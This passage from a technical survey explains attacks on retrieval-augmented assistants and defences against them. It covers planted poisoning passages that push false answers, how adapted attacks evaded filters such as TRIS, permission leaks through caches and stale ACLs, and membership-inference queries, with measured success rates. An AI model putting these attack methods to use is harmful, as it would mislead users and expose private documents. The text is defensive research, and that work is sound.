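Here n is the number of words (in practice, tokens) and p is the probability the model assigns to each one. If every word has a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30, equivalent to a choice among 30 equally likely words each time. Perplexity is very high for strings of random characters and low for fluent prose.

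Attackers can easily use a language model to write fluent text, which is usually predictable under other language models too. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, with GPT-2, a small early model. On Natural Questions, their planted texts had a mean perplexity of 55 and genuine texts a mean of 32, but the two ranges overlap so much that any threshold would either miss many planted texts or remove many genuine ones. Thornton puts the usual range for technical documentation at 50 to 80 on GPT-2, so a filter strict enough to catch these planted texts might also remove much of that documentation.

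The filter Zhang and colleagues tested had almost no effect. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 60%, and the rate for one variant of CorruptRAG rose from 89% to 90%.

Whether a text looks odd also depends on the surrounding documents. Thornton tested a detector that looks for rare words, using planted texts about security attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of planted texts found with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.40 among general Wikipedia articles and 0.01 on the security site. Words such as "bypass" are rare in an encyclopedia but routine among security professionals. An operator who tests a filter on general text may therefore overestimate how well it will work on specialised documents.

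These results support Xu and colleagues' concern about such filters. A filter for unusual text can still remove crude or copied attacks, but it can also treat honest people unfairly, because text from customers who paste error logs or write in a second language may be less predictable than an attacker's.

### Weighting sources

Provenance doesn't depend on how well a text is written. An application can use it by multiplying each chunk's similarity by a weight for its source. Suppose the router company gives the wiki and the contracts a weight of 1 and the forum 0.7, and an outsider plants a forum thread with a similarity of 0.98 to the refund question.

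| Text | Similarity | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on refunds | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Planted forum thread | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Contract clause | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Honest forum thread | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The planted thread falls from first place to second, but with k = 2 it still enters the prompt. If the forum's weight were 0.6, the thread would score 0.59 and the contract clause would replace it, which would not help the customer. Weights change the order of the results, but the search still returns k of them.

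A minimum score solves that problem but can also exclude the only relevant documents. With a threshold of 0.7, only the wiki page would reach the prompt. But for an error code discussed only on the forum, even a perfect match would score no more than 0.7, and the assistant would have almost nothing to work with. The company could apply the threshold only to topics where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, such as refunds and safety, and let the assistant use forum threads for other topics if it tells the customer where the advice came from.

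The weights must come from records the company controls. Retrieval scores are a poor substitute because an attacker can raise them by writing text designed to rank highly. A learned trust score avoids this weakness but can be wrong in other ways. TrustRAG, a 2025 defence unrelated to the blockchain proposal of the same name, combines such a score with an optional check by a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%. Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of the newest attack they tested only from 72% to 48%.

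### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits how much any single passage can influence the answer. The model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage. The system then extracts keywords from these answers and produces the final answer from the keywords that enough of the answers share.

Suppose the search returns ten passages. Two are planted and support the same false answer, six support the right answer, and two don't address the question. If the model answers from each passage separately and the most common answer wins, the right answer wins by six votes to two. Each planted passage can change only its own vote, whereas if the model read all ten together, one planted passage could make it ignore the rest.

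This makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage. In the worst case, each additional planted passage replaces one that supports the right answer, so a third would make the vote five to three, and a fourth would tie the vote at four to four. The right answer in this example is therefore safe against three planted passages, whatever they contain, as long as the model reads the honest passages correctly.

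Now suppose that only one good passage exists, as is likely when the wiki has a single page on the subject.

| Passages retrieved | Right answer | False answer | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six good, two planted, two irrelevant | 6 | 2 | 2 | Right answer |
| One good, one planted, eight irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |
| One good, two planted, seven irrelevant | 1 | 2 | 7 | False answer |

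Two planted passages are now enough to win the vote, and voting makes the problem worse because it gives a stranger's post the same weight as the company's official page. Requiring at least three matching votes would prevent the false answer, but the assistant would then refuse to answer even when nobody had planted anything.

Splitting documents into chunks can also distort the vote. When neighbouring chunks overlap by half, the same false sentence can appear in two of them and give a single planted document two votes. One person can also get extra votes by posting under several names. The router company should use the labels it attached during ingestion to count votes by source or author rather than by chunk.

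Four sets of measurements show how much the results depend on the share of planted passages. Besides Zhang and Yang, two groups tested RobustRAG as a baseline for their own defences: Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, and Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*. All figures below are for Natural Questions. The attack is PoisonedRAG except in the last row, which shows the new attack by Yang and colleagues.

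| Test | Planted passages among those retrieved | Success without defence | Success with RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Munir and colleagues | At most 5 of 50 | 67% | 2% |
| Quan and colleagues, three models | 1 of 10 | 38–40% | 6–18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 4.8 of 5 | 62% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues | About 4.2 of 5 | 72% | 69% |

RobustRAG helped most when planted passages were a small minority, as expected from its voting rule. The models and set-ups differ, so only the general pattern is reliable. The 2% figure may also be too favourable, because a smaller rerun of 30 questions with the same voting rule gave 17%.

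Reading passages separately makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them. For example, one passage may list the serial numbers covered by a recall and another may contain the instructions for owners of recalled routers. In the tests by Quan and colleagues with no attack, RobustRAG reduced accuracy on HotpotQA from 71–76% to 55–57%. It is also slow, because the model must run once per passage. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per question, compared with 2 seconds without a defence.

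### RAGSentinel and TRIS

RAGSentinel looks for passages that disagree with the majority, but it doesn't ask the main model to answer from each one. A separate, smaller model first processes the question alone and then the question with each passage. The defence records how much each passage shifts the smaller model's internal representation:

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

Here h₀ is the representation of the question alone, and hᵢ the representation with passage i. After limiting extreme values, the defence subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. In one dimension this is the ordinary median. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, the mean is 2.8 but the median is 1, because a single extreme value can't move the median away from the majority. The defence removes the passages whose shifts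 lie farthest from the geometric median and keeps at most half of all the passages.

Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with three models, three attacks and one planted passage among ten. They compared it with RobustRAG, InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG and CrAM, another consistency filter. RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rate in most cases, and its rate never exceeded 11%. It took about one second per question on Natural Questions, compared with half a second with no defence and three seconds for RobustRAG.

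RAGSentinel also removed useful passages. With Llama 3.1 8B and no attack, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, with the same model on Natural Questions, RAGSentinel gave the right answer 68% of the time and the attacker's answer 3% of the time, compared with 80% and 9% for TrustRAG. An operator choosing between them would have to decide whether avoiding six more of the attacker's answers per hundred attacked questions justifies losing twelve right ones.

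RAGSentinel comes with a proof that it removes every planted passage if planted passages are in the minority and their representations are clearly separate from those of the honest passages. The second condition assumes much of what a defender would want to prove, since the theorem doesn't cover a false passage whose representation in the smaller model resembles that of an honest one. With four or five planted passages out of ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one. The researchers also assume that the attacker has no access to the smaller model. The one they used is publicly available, so this protection depends on keeping secret which model was chosen.

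TRIS puts up to three filters between the search and the model. One converts the retrieved passages into embeddings with a second embedding model, groups them and keeps the largest group. Another rejects passages whose opening words closely match the question, a pattern common in published attacks. An optional third filter has a language model compare each passage with what it learned in training.

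Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each of the same three collections. The search returned 50 passages, and the attack planted five. The table shows the success rate of PoisonedRAG, followed by the share of correct answers during the attack.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 33% | 87%, 13% | 64%, 32% |
| RobustRAG | 2%, 63% | 1%, 5% | 5%, 76% |
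| TrustRAG | 2%, 74% | 11%, 57% | 20%, 60% |
| TRIS | 3%, 74% | 14%, 58% | 4%, 76% |

The researchers don't claim that TRIS beats well-tuned versions of the other two. RobustRAG did much better on HotpotQA in a smaller test with a different setting, where it answered 67% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. The main advantage of TRIS is that it needs less computation. Its first two filters take about 12 milliseconds and a whole answer takes about 0.35 seconds, whereas RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

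Nearly all the protection in this test came from the check on opening words, which alone reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. When the researchers adapted the planted texts to avoid that check, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA with the first two filters in place. Adding the third filter lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. TRIS also needs many passages to compare. When the search returned only five, the attack succeeded between 85% and 93% of the time.

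The third filter depends on what the language model learned in training. In a test of ten questions about later events, the filter returned no judgement on any of them and kept every passage. Keeping unjudged passages avoids discarding legitimate text, and the first two filters still removed all the planted passages in that test. But most questions to the router company also concern things the model never learned, such as the company's refund terms or the fault in last month's firmware. For those questions, the third filter could add 16 seconds to each answer and the company would still have to rely on the faster filters.

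## Retrieval permissions: who may read what

Filters against poisoning remove text that nobody should receive. The contracts folder holds accurate text that some people should receive and others should not.

The router company's assistant searches the folder through a connector account that can open every contract, but it answers customers, support agents and lawyers, who have different rights. The folder's access check doesn't help, because it only checks the connector's account. This is the confused deputy problem again. For each question, the application has to check which files the folder would let that person open.

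### One question, three designs

Suppose a support agent asks what discount Northgate, an invented reseller, gets on replacement routers. Support agents may read every source except the contracts. Of the five chunks most similar to the question, four come from contracts and one comes from an email in which Northgate complains about a late delivery.

*VADER* (2026), a paper on filtered search, defines three points at which an application can apply the agent's permissions. Pre-filtering removes the forbidden entries and then compares the query with all the others. Post-filtering searches everything and then removes forbidden results. Inline filtering applies the permissions during the search.

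| Design | What enters the prompt | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Four contract chunks and the email | Probably the discount |
| Filtering after the search | The email | An answer based on one message |
| Filtering before or during the search | The email and the next four chunks the agent may read | An answer based on five permitted chunks, without the discount |

Filtering before or after the search keeps the discount out of the prompt, but filtering afterwards leaves one chunk instead of five. If a user may read a share s of the knowledge base, and permissions are unrelated to subject, an average of k × s out of k results remain after filtering. With s = 0.2, an average of one result in five remains, and about a third of the time (0.8⁵) none of the five do.

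The application can compensate by fetching about k / s results, which is 25 here. *Compass* (2025) explains that this is unreliable because it is hard to predict how many results will pass, so the system often has to search again for larger and larger numbers of results. Permissions also tend to follow subject. Most text about Northgate's discount is in the contracts folder, so the first 25 results might all be forbidden.

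A short list can suggest that restricted documents were removed. If the assistant normally cites five sources but only one for Northgate, the agent can guess that restricted documents about Northgate exist. Filtering before or during the search removes this clue, as long as there are enough permitted chunks to fill the list.

Refusals can give away the same information. *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Tackman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for patient profiles that filters after the search. When a user with limited rights asked about a named patient's treatment plan, the system replied that it had no access to the plan and suggested asking a particular user who had full rights. That reply is helpful, but it suggests that the plan exists. A safer assistant would give the same reply whether the documents were missing or forbidden, although some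 people would then waste time looking for documents that don't exist.

### What filtering costs

Most vector databases use an approximate index to save time. In the common graph type, each entry links to similar ones, and the search follows links towards the query without visiting most of the collection. The search can miss good matches, so researchers measure its recall, the share of the best permitted results that it finds.

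Filtering after the search takes the most computation for users who may read very little, because the search has to consider more candidates to keep the same recall. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) calculates the increase by dividing the number of entries in the index by the number the user may read, and rounding up. For someone who may read 36,000 of a million chunks, the search has to consider about 28 times as many candidates. For someone who may read 800,000, it has to consider about twice as many.

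*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed and storage use of two ways to enforce read permissions, using a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. A role is a set of rights that several people share, such as those of an account manager. The baseline was a single shared index whose results the database filtered after each search. The alternative, a separate index for each role, was faster but stored another copy of a text for every role that could read it.

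HoneyBee is a compromise between the two. It starts with one index and repeatedly moves roles into new ones, choosing the moves that save the most time relative to the storage they add. The table compares it with the baseline at 95% recall.

| Pattern of permissions | Average share a user may read | Storage with one index per role | HoneyBee compared with filtering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 6 times faster with 1.4 times the storage |
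| Random | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 1.3 times faster with 1.9 times the storage |
| Two layers of roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7 times | Over twice as fast with about 3 times the storage |
| Two layers of roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7 times | Little to gain, because even separate indexes were hardly faster |

The sixfold gain is the best case, and a program generated all the permissions, so a real company might gain much less. The extra indexes save time, but some of HoneyBee's indexes mix permitted and forbidden texts, so it still has to filter the results from those by permission.

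Han and colleagues report searches 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee's when each user has one role. Their design first groups texts by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. But they found that searching a shared index and then filtering the results was more efficient for users who may read most of the collection.

A program that filters first can skip the approximate index and compare the query with every permitted chunk. This misses nothing, but the time it takes grows with the number of permitted chunks. In *RACORN*'s (2026) tests, this was the fastest method when only 0.1% of the collection passed the filter. It was 6 to 238 times faster than the paper's own method, which filters during the search. Two older methods that also filter during the search, ACORN-1 and NaviX, had a recall below 3% at that level.

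Those timings assume that the program already has the list of permitted entries, and making the list can be the slow part. *PipeANN-Filter* (2026) attributes the low throughput of Milvus, a widely used vector database, to the scanning Milvus does before each filtered search. In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026) made the list in less than a millisecond, even for their largest datasets, but their filters were simple thresholds on film ratings and review votes. Working out which nested groups a person belongs to could take longer.

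Amanbayev and colleagues also show that a product can filter before searching and still miss permitted results. With the search library FAISS, their program listed the permitted entries and then searched an approximate index, and recall fell as the filter became stricter. Recall stayed higher with Milvus, partly because it switched to exact comparison when few entries passed the filter. The database extension pgvector filtered after searching, and often used its approximate index even when an exact search would have taken about as long and found everything.

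The router company's collection is probably small enough for an exact search of the permitted chunks. A larger operator should measure recall separately for the users with the narrowest rights, because an average over all users can hide poor results for a few. Han and colleagues point out that missing a record a doctor is allowed to read could change a treatment decision.

### Tests of complete systems

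Research on search speed treats permissions as one more filter and doesn't examine the answers. Few studies test permissions in a complete retrieval application. Of the 19 defence papers on access control and privacy in their survey, Xu and colleagues describe only two as enforcing authorisation. One is the patient-profile system by Chen and colleagues, which the survey calls AC-RAG. The other, Retrieval Pivot, is for knowledge stored as a graph of linked items and checks the user's rights at every step. Without those checks, a search could start at a permitted item and follow a link to a forbidden one.

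Chen and colleagues tested AC-RAG on 40 patient profiles written by GPT-4, with one group of users who could read every profile and another who could read only three. For the questions they tried, the answers followed the permissions. They also compared answer quality with that of a system that put all 40 profiles into the prompt. AC-RAG scored slightly higher for relevance, 0.98 against 0.96, but this comparison doesn't measure any loss of quality caused by the permission filter.

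A follow-up paper, *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (Chen and Taipalus, 2026), moved the filter into the search. It used 16,412 medical questions and answers, each labelled with a type such as symptoms or treatment. A database records which types each role may read. A language model identifies the type a question concerns, and the search returns material of that type only if the user's role may read it.

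On 500 questions, the system retrieved text with a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for a system without filters, and the correctness of its answers was 0.56, compared with 0.49. Permissions alone don't explain the improvement, because the system also filtered by topic. The design is still useful for safety because the language model can narrow the search but can't change what a role may read, which only the database determines.

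The database can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a patient gets an answer about symptoms, although the written policy lists symptoms among the additional categories for doctors. A filter can't detect such a mistake, because it enforces whatever permissions it receives.

### When permissions go stale

To filter a search, the application usually keeps its own copy of each document's permissions. Suppose it copies the contracts folder's ACL every night at 02:00. At 09:00 on Tuesday, an account manager moves to another team and an administrator removes their access. The change takes effect in the folder immediately, but the assistant continues to answer their questions from the contracts until 02:00 on Wednesday, 17 hours later. If Wednesday's copy fails, the exposure lasts 41 hours.

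Copying the ACL every hour would cut the delay to an hour at most. The company could also keep the nightly copy for the search and have the application check the folder's current permissions for each selected document just before the text enters the prompt. With five chunks, that takes at most five requests. Mu and colleagues describe newer designs that include a similar recheck.

The second check catches access that someone has lost but not access that someone has just gained, because a document excluded by the old copy never reaches the second check. A new account manager might have to wait until the next day for answers from the contracts. When the folder doesn't respond, the application should leave the chunk out, which makes the assistant less useful during an outage but doesn't expose anything.

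Text that has already entered a conversation needs a separate permission check. If the account manager asked about Northgate on Monday and returns to the same conversation on Tuesday afternoon, the contract clause may still be in the prompt. The application could record which documents a conversation has used and recheck the user's permission to read them before it continues. Saved notes need the same check.

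### Groups and inherited rights

An ACL often names groups instead of individual people. If the application's copy replaces each group with a list of its members, every staff change requires an update to every document the group may read. If the copy keeps the group's name and looks up its members for each question, removing someone from the group takes effect immediately.

In HoneyBee, Zhong and colleagues rely on the fact that companies usually have far fewer roles than users, and that people change roles more often than the roles themselves change. Adding a user to an existing role changes only a table that directs the user's searches to the right indexes. But after more than about five new roles were added, searches became slower than they would have been with freshly built indexes.

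Han and colleagues warn that removing a role's entries from a single graph index can break the links between the remaining entries and force a full rebuild. An operator may want to postpone the rebuild, so the permission check should not depend on it. That way, a withdrawn contract stops reaching the prompt even while its chunks are still in the index.

Ingestion can also lose inherited permissions. A contract may inherit its permissions from its folder and have no ACL of its own. If the application treats a missing ACL as permission for everyone, everyone can read all such contracts. A connector that checks only for changed text may also keep a page's old permissions after someone moves it from the wiki to the contracts folder, because the move doesn't change the page's text or hash.

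Some systems also let an administrator exclude one person from a document that the rest of the group may read. HoneyBee's permission model cannot express such an exception, because it gives each user all the rights of every role they hold. A reviewer should therefore test awkward cases, such as a nested group, a moved file and an excluded person.

### Caches, summaries and drafts for other people

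A cache can bypass a permission filter that works correctly. Suppose a lawyer asks about Northgate's discount and the application saves the answer. If a support agent later asks the same question, the application may return the saved answer without running a search, and so without checking the agent's permissions. *Role-Based Contextual Isolation in RAG*, a guidance page from the consultancy Rubinlake, lists caches among the places where restricted information can leak, along with summaries, tool output and AI agents' memory.

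If the application already records which documents each saved answer used, so that it can handle deletions, it can also check whether a new user may read all of them. A separate cache for each combination of roles is simpler, but fewer questions can be answered from a cache, and the application has to clear the relevant entries when a role's rights change.

A summary that draws on several sources should be readable only by people who may read all of them. If a summary uses one document that Ana, Ben and Carla may read and another that only Carla and Dev may read, only Carla may read the summary. With more sources, there may be no one who is allowed to read it.

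*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to language models that a company trains further on its own documents. Only people who may read all the training documents may use such a model. To avoid training a model that nobody may use, the company can choose the audience first and then train only on documents that everyone in it may read. Microsoft uses a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, its product for adapting models to a company's data. The router company could do the same with summaries, writing one for customers from public wiki pages and another for legal staff from contracts.

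Checking only the permissions of the person asking isn't always enough, because other people may read the result. When a support agent asks for a draft reply to a customer, the agent is allowed to read other customers' emails, but the recipient isn't. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the application should check the rights of everyone involved before it gives any text to the model. That includes everyone copied on an email or able to open a shared document.

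Bhatt and colleagues would have the application leave out any retrieved document that the recipient may not read, or ask the sender for explicit consent to include it. If the assistant sends email without review, they would have the application leave the document out. The rule could make drafts less useful. For example, a reply to a customer could use public pages and the customer's own emails, but not an internal note that explains the fault. Asking for consent restores some of that usefulness, but the protection then depends on the agent noticing what the draft reveals.

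### Several customers in one index

Separation matters more when one application serves several organisations. Suppose the router company offers its assistant to resellers, who upload their own price lists and customer emails. If the resellers share one index, a single query without the right filter can give one reseller another's prices.

A separate index for each reseller reduces that risk, because a forgotten filter can then expose only the reseller's own documents. Storage is also less of a problem than in the HoneyBee tests, where separate indexes took up more space because many roles could read the same texts. Competing resellers would have few documents in common. Running many indexes still takes work, but small ones can be simple lists. Han and colleagues found that comparing a query with every entry is faster than using a graph index when a collection is small.

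Zhong and colleagues describe Curator, a system that shares one index more efficiently by grouping similar texts from all customers and using Bloom filters to skip groups that contain nothing a given customer may read. A Bloom filter is a compact record that can wrongly indicate that an item is present but never wrongly indicate that it is absent. The search can therefore skip groups without missing permitted texts, but the application still needs an exact permission check on each result.

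In either design, the customer's identity has to come from the login. If the model fills in the customer's name when it calls the search tool, it could open the wrong collection by mistake or because a user typed a competitor's name.

### Why telling the model to withhold text is not access control

If a developer skips the filter and gives the model all the search results, restricted text ends up in the same prompt as whatever the user typed. The developer could instruct the model to reveal contract terms only to account managers, which is easier than building a filter and may work in most conversations, but a user's message might still get the model to reveal them.

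Bhatt and colleagues call defences of this kind probabilistic because they work only some of the time. An ACL check always gives the same result for the same user and document, provided the code and the permissions are correct. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) criticises most existing approaches for overlooking the risk of giving restricted information directly to the model.

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools check an answer for patterns such as card numbers or apply rules about certain types of content. Bhatt and colleagues point out that these tools can't determine whether the answer came from a document the user may not read. A 12% discount copied from Northgate's contract looks the same as a 12% discount from a public price list.

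Retrieved text in the prompt may also end up in conversation logs, where engineers or an outside supplier can read it even if the model never reveals it to the user. A reviewer testing permissions should therefore inspect the retrieved chunks and the full prompt. A refusal in the chat window doesn't show whether the filter worked, because the model may have received the restricted text and withheld it.

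### Broken checks and oversharing

When an assistant reveals something it shouldn't, the application's permission check may have failed, or it may have correctly enforced permissions that were too broad. The second problem is called oversharing. For example, an employee might save a salary spreadsheet in a folder that all staff can open. Other staff may not find it for years because they don't know where to look. Once the assistant indexes the folder, anyone who asks about pay may get an answer from the spreadsheet.

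Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Whether that was oversharing depends on whether the same people could already open those items without Copilot. A reviewer can settle a particular case by asking the user to open the document at its source.

| Fault | Can the user open the document at its source? | What needs repair |
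|---|---|---|
| Broken permission check | No | The application's filter |
| Stale permissions | Not any more | The refresh, or the final check |
| Oversharing | Yes, but they shouldn't be able to | The permissions at the source |
| Broken label check | Yes, and they should be able to | The rule that keeps labelled text away from the assistant |

The last row describes a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in early 2026. Companies can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and files, and set a DLP policy that stops Copilot from using the labelled items. Such a policy restricts more than an ACL does. People may read a confidential email they wrote, but Copilot isn't supposed to summarise it for them.

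Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the policy failing on 21 January. In a service notice of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and so may contain emails from other people.

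Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement quoted by GMX, that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" but that Copilot should have excluded the content. By then, Microsoft had deployed a configuration update worldwide. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company also said that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see.

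If that is right, the permission check worked but the label check failed. A user could get a summary of their own confidential email, but not of an email that only a colleague could open. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in an incident database, states that the bug led to privacy breaches. An AI system generated the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence against Microsoft's narrower account.

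Even a working label check can reveal that a document exists, as AC-RAG's refusals do. Office 365 IT Pros describes a test with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content because of its sensitivity.

The salary spreadsheet's permissions allowed everyone to read it, so a better filter would not have protected it. Before indexing a folder, the router company could list the documents that all staff can open, ask their owners to review the ones about pay, contracts or complaints, and leave the folder out of the index until the review is finished. The spreadsheet's owner would still have to correct its permissions at the source, because anyone who found the file without the assistant could also open it.

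## What answers and stored embeddings reveal

Permission filters control which documents enter the prompt, but not how much an answer reveals about a document that the assistant may use but the person asking may not read. For example, the router company might let the assistant use past customers' emails to tell a new customer how others fixed the same fault. These emails would pass the filter because the company has approved that use, but no customer should be able to find out who else wrote in or what they said. Someone who copies the vector database bypasses the filter entirely.

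### The membership game

Suppose an addiction clinic runs an assistant that answers questions using letters about past patients. An employer has a copy of a doctor's letter recommending treatment for an employee and wants to know whether the employee went to this clinic. The employer already knows what the letter says, so the secret is whether the clinic has it.

Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference as a game between an adversary, here the employer, and a challenger who runs the system:

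1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a letter that is in the clinic's knowledge base, and on tails, one that isn't.
2. The adversary sends a question. The assistant retrieves its top-k documents and writes an answer.
3. The challenger gives the adversary the question, the answer and the letter.
4. The adversary guesses whether the letter is in the knowledge base, and wins if the guess is right.

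An adversary who learns nothing from the answer has a 50% chance of winning. Under the paper's definition, the assistant protects membership if no adversary with realistic computing power can change that chance by more than a negligible amount, δ.

The adversary in this game has only one question and must send it before seeing the letter. A real employer would have an easier task, with the letter in hand from the start and the chance to ask several questions about its details. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this more realistic kind of attack. The attacker has a candidate document, asks five ordinary-looking questions about it, and sees only the text of the answers. If the answers contain claims that the document supports, the document is probably in the knowledge base.

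The experiments used three public collections of medical and scientific texts, each with 1,000 documents in the knowledge base and 1,000 outside it. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the attack scores a document in the knowledge base higher than one outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows the range across four language models.

| Collection | AUC | Members found when 1% of non-members raise a false alarm |
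|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.84–0.99 | 34–78% |
| SCIDOCS | 0.80–0.99 | 31–91% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.76–0.89 | 31–71% |

Half the documents in this test were in the knowledge base. If an attacker's candidates were less likely to be in it, more of the positive results would be wrong. In the best result, the attack detected 91% of the documents in the knowledge base and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, an employer who already thought the odds were even could be about 99% sure after a positive result. If only one candidate letter in 1,000 were in the knowledge base, about one positive result in 12 would be correct. The attack is therefore most dangerous for people whom someone already suspects.

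*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker effect on more private material. An older attack that uses 30 questions per document had an AUC of about 0.6 on a knowledge base of about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. This is a reason not to expect 0.99 everywhere, but it doesn't show that medical conversations are safer, because the two studies used different attacks and models.

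The attack's questions are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary ones. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged about 6% of them. Another detector, which looks for questions that match a single document unusually closely, caught more, but its false-alarm rate was as high as 88%.

### Why noisy ranking doesn't hide a document

Arzanipour and colleagues propose protecting membership with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the output of a randomised program. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections X and X′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible outputs,

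Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, one document hardly changes the probabilities. The second parameter, δ, allows for failure, and designers usually keep it very small, for example at 0.0001.

Their retriever adds random noise to every document's relevance score and returns the k documents with the highest noisy scores. They state that this retriever satisfies the definition. The answer would then satisfy it too, because the model gets information about the collection only through the retriever.

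But a retriever that returns real documents can't give a useful guarantee for a document it is likely to return. Let S be all outputs that include the patient's letter, and suppose the search returns the letter with probability p when the clinic has it. When the clinic doesn't have it, the search can never return it, so the definition requires

p ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ

If a question about the letter retrieves it 90% of the time, δ must be at least 0.9, which allows the guarantee to fail nine times out of ten. More noise would make retrieval less likely, but a δ of 0.0001 would require the search to return the letter at most once in 10,000 tries, so the assistant could hardly ever use it. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of privacy guarantees for RAG, makes the same argument about assistants that display their sources. Choosing at random which real documents to show doesn't avoid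 the problem.

An answer can still be more private than the documents retrieved for it, since the model may use little of what it receives. But the designer has to prove that separately, because the ranking has no privacy guarantee that would extend to the answer.

The noise also damages the ranking. At ε = 10, a weak privacy setting, the paper's example noise has an average size of 0.1. The correct wiki page in the refund example had a similarity of 0.96. Among a million unrelated documents with a true similarity of 0, about 34 would score above that by chance, so the wiki page would usually drop out of the top five. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, warns that small changes to the scores can change which documents reach the model and make the answers worse.

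Noise is more useful when an application releases only the scores. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds noise to similarity scores and then adjusts any that fall outside the possible range. Its guarantee also covers rankings computed from those scores, provided that nothing else reads the collection. An assistant that then fetches the real text breaks that condition.

Arzanipour and colleagues make a second mistake, which would matter even if the ranking were private. The adversary's advantage is how much more often they guess "present" when the document is there than when it isn't. The paper limits this advantage to δ, but the definition gives only

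advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) · Pr["present" when absent] + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.105, roughly a thousand times δ. With ε = 1 it is 1.72, which rules nothing out because an advantage can't exceed 1. The inequalities that Zhang gives for false alarms and misses lead to a tighter limit. An adversary can win at most (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1) of the coin-flip games:

| ε | Largest share of games an adversary can win |
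|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% |

Real attacks may fall far short of these limits. But many published systems report an ε of 5 or 10, at which the mathematical guarantee still allows almost perfect guessing. The main evidence that these systems protect anyone comes from testing them against known attacks.

### What private generation costs

Systems that protect the answer itself don't release any single document. They release only what many documents support, with some noise added.

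*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs 30 to 50 copies of a model, each with a different retrieved document. The copies vote on each token of the answer, and noise added to the count hides the effect of any one document. If enough copies choose the token the model would write without any documents, the system uses that token and saves its privacy budget, the total ε allowed. With a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the best accuracy on trivia questions was 48% at ε = 5, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. Across models and datasets, the system beat the same model without retrieval mostly when ε was 10 or more.

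Those questions suited the method because Koga and colleagues left out any with fewer than 20 relevant documents. When only a few documents contain the answer, replacing one changes the vote too much. The router company's refund terms are on a single wiki page, so only one copy of the model would have the right answer, and the system would hide that copy's vote.

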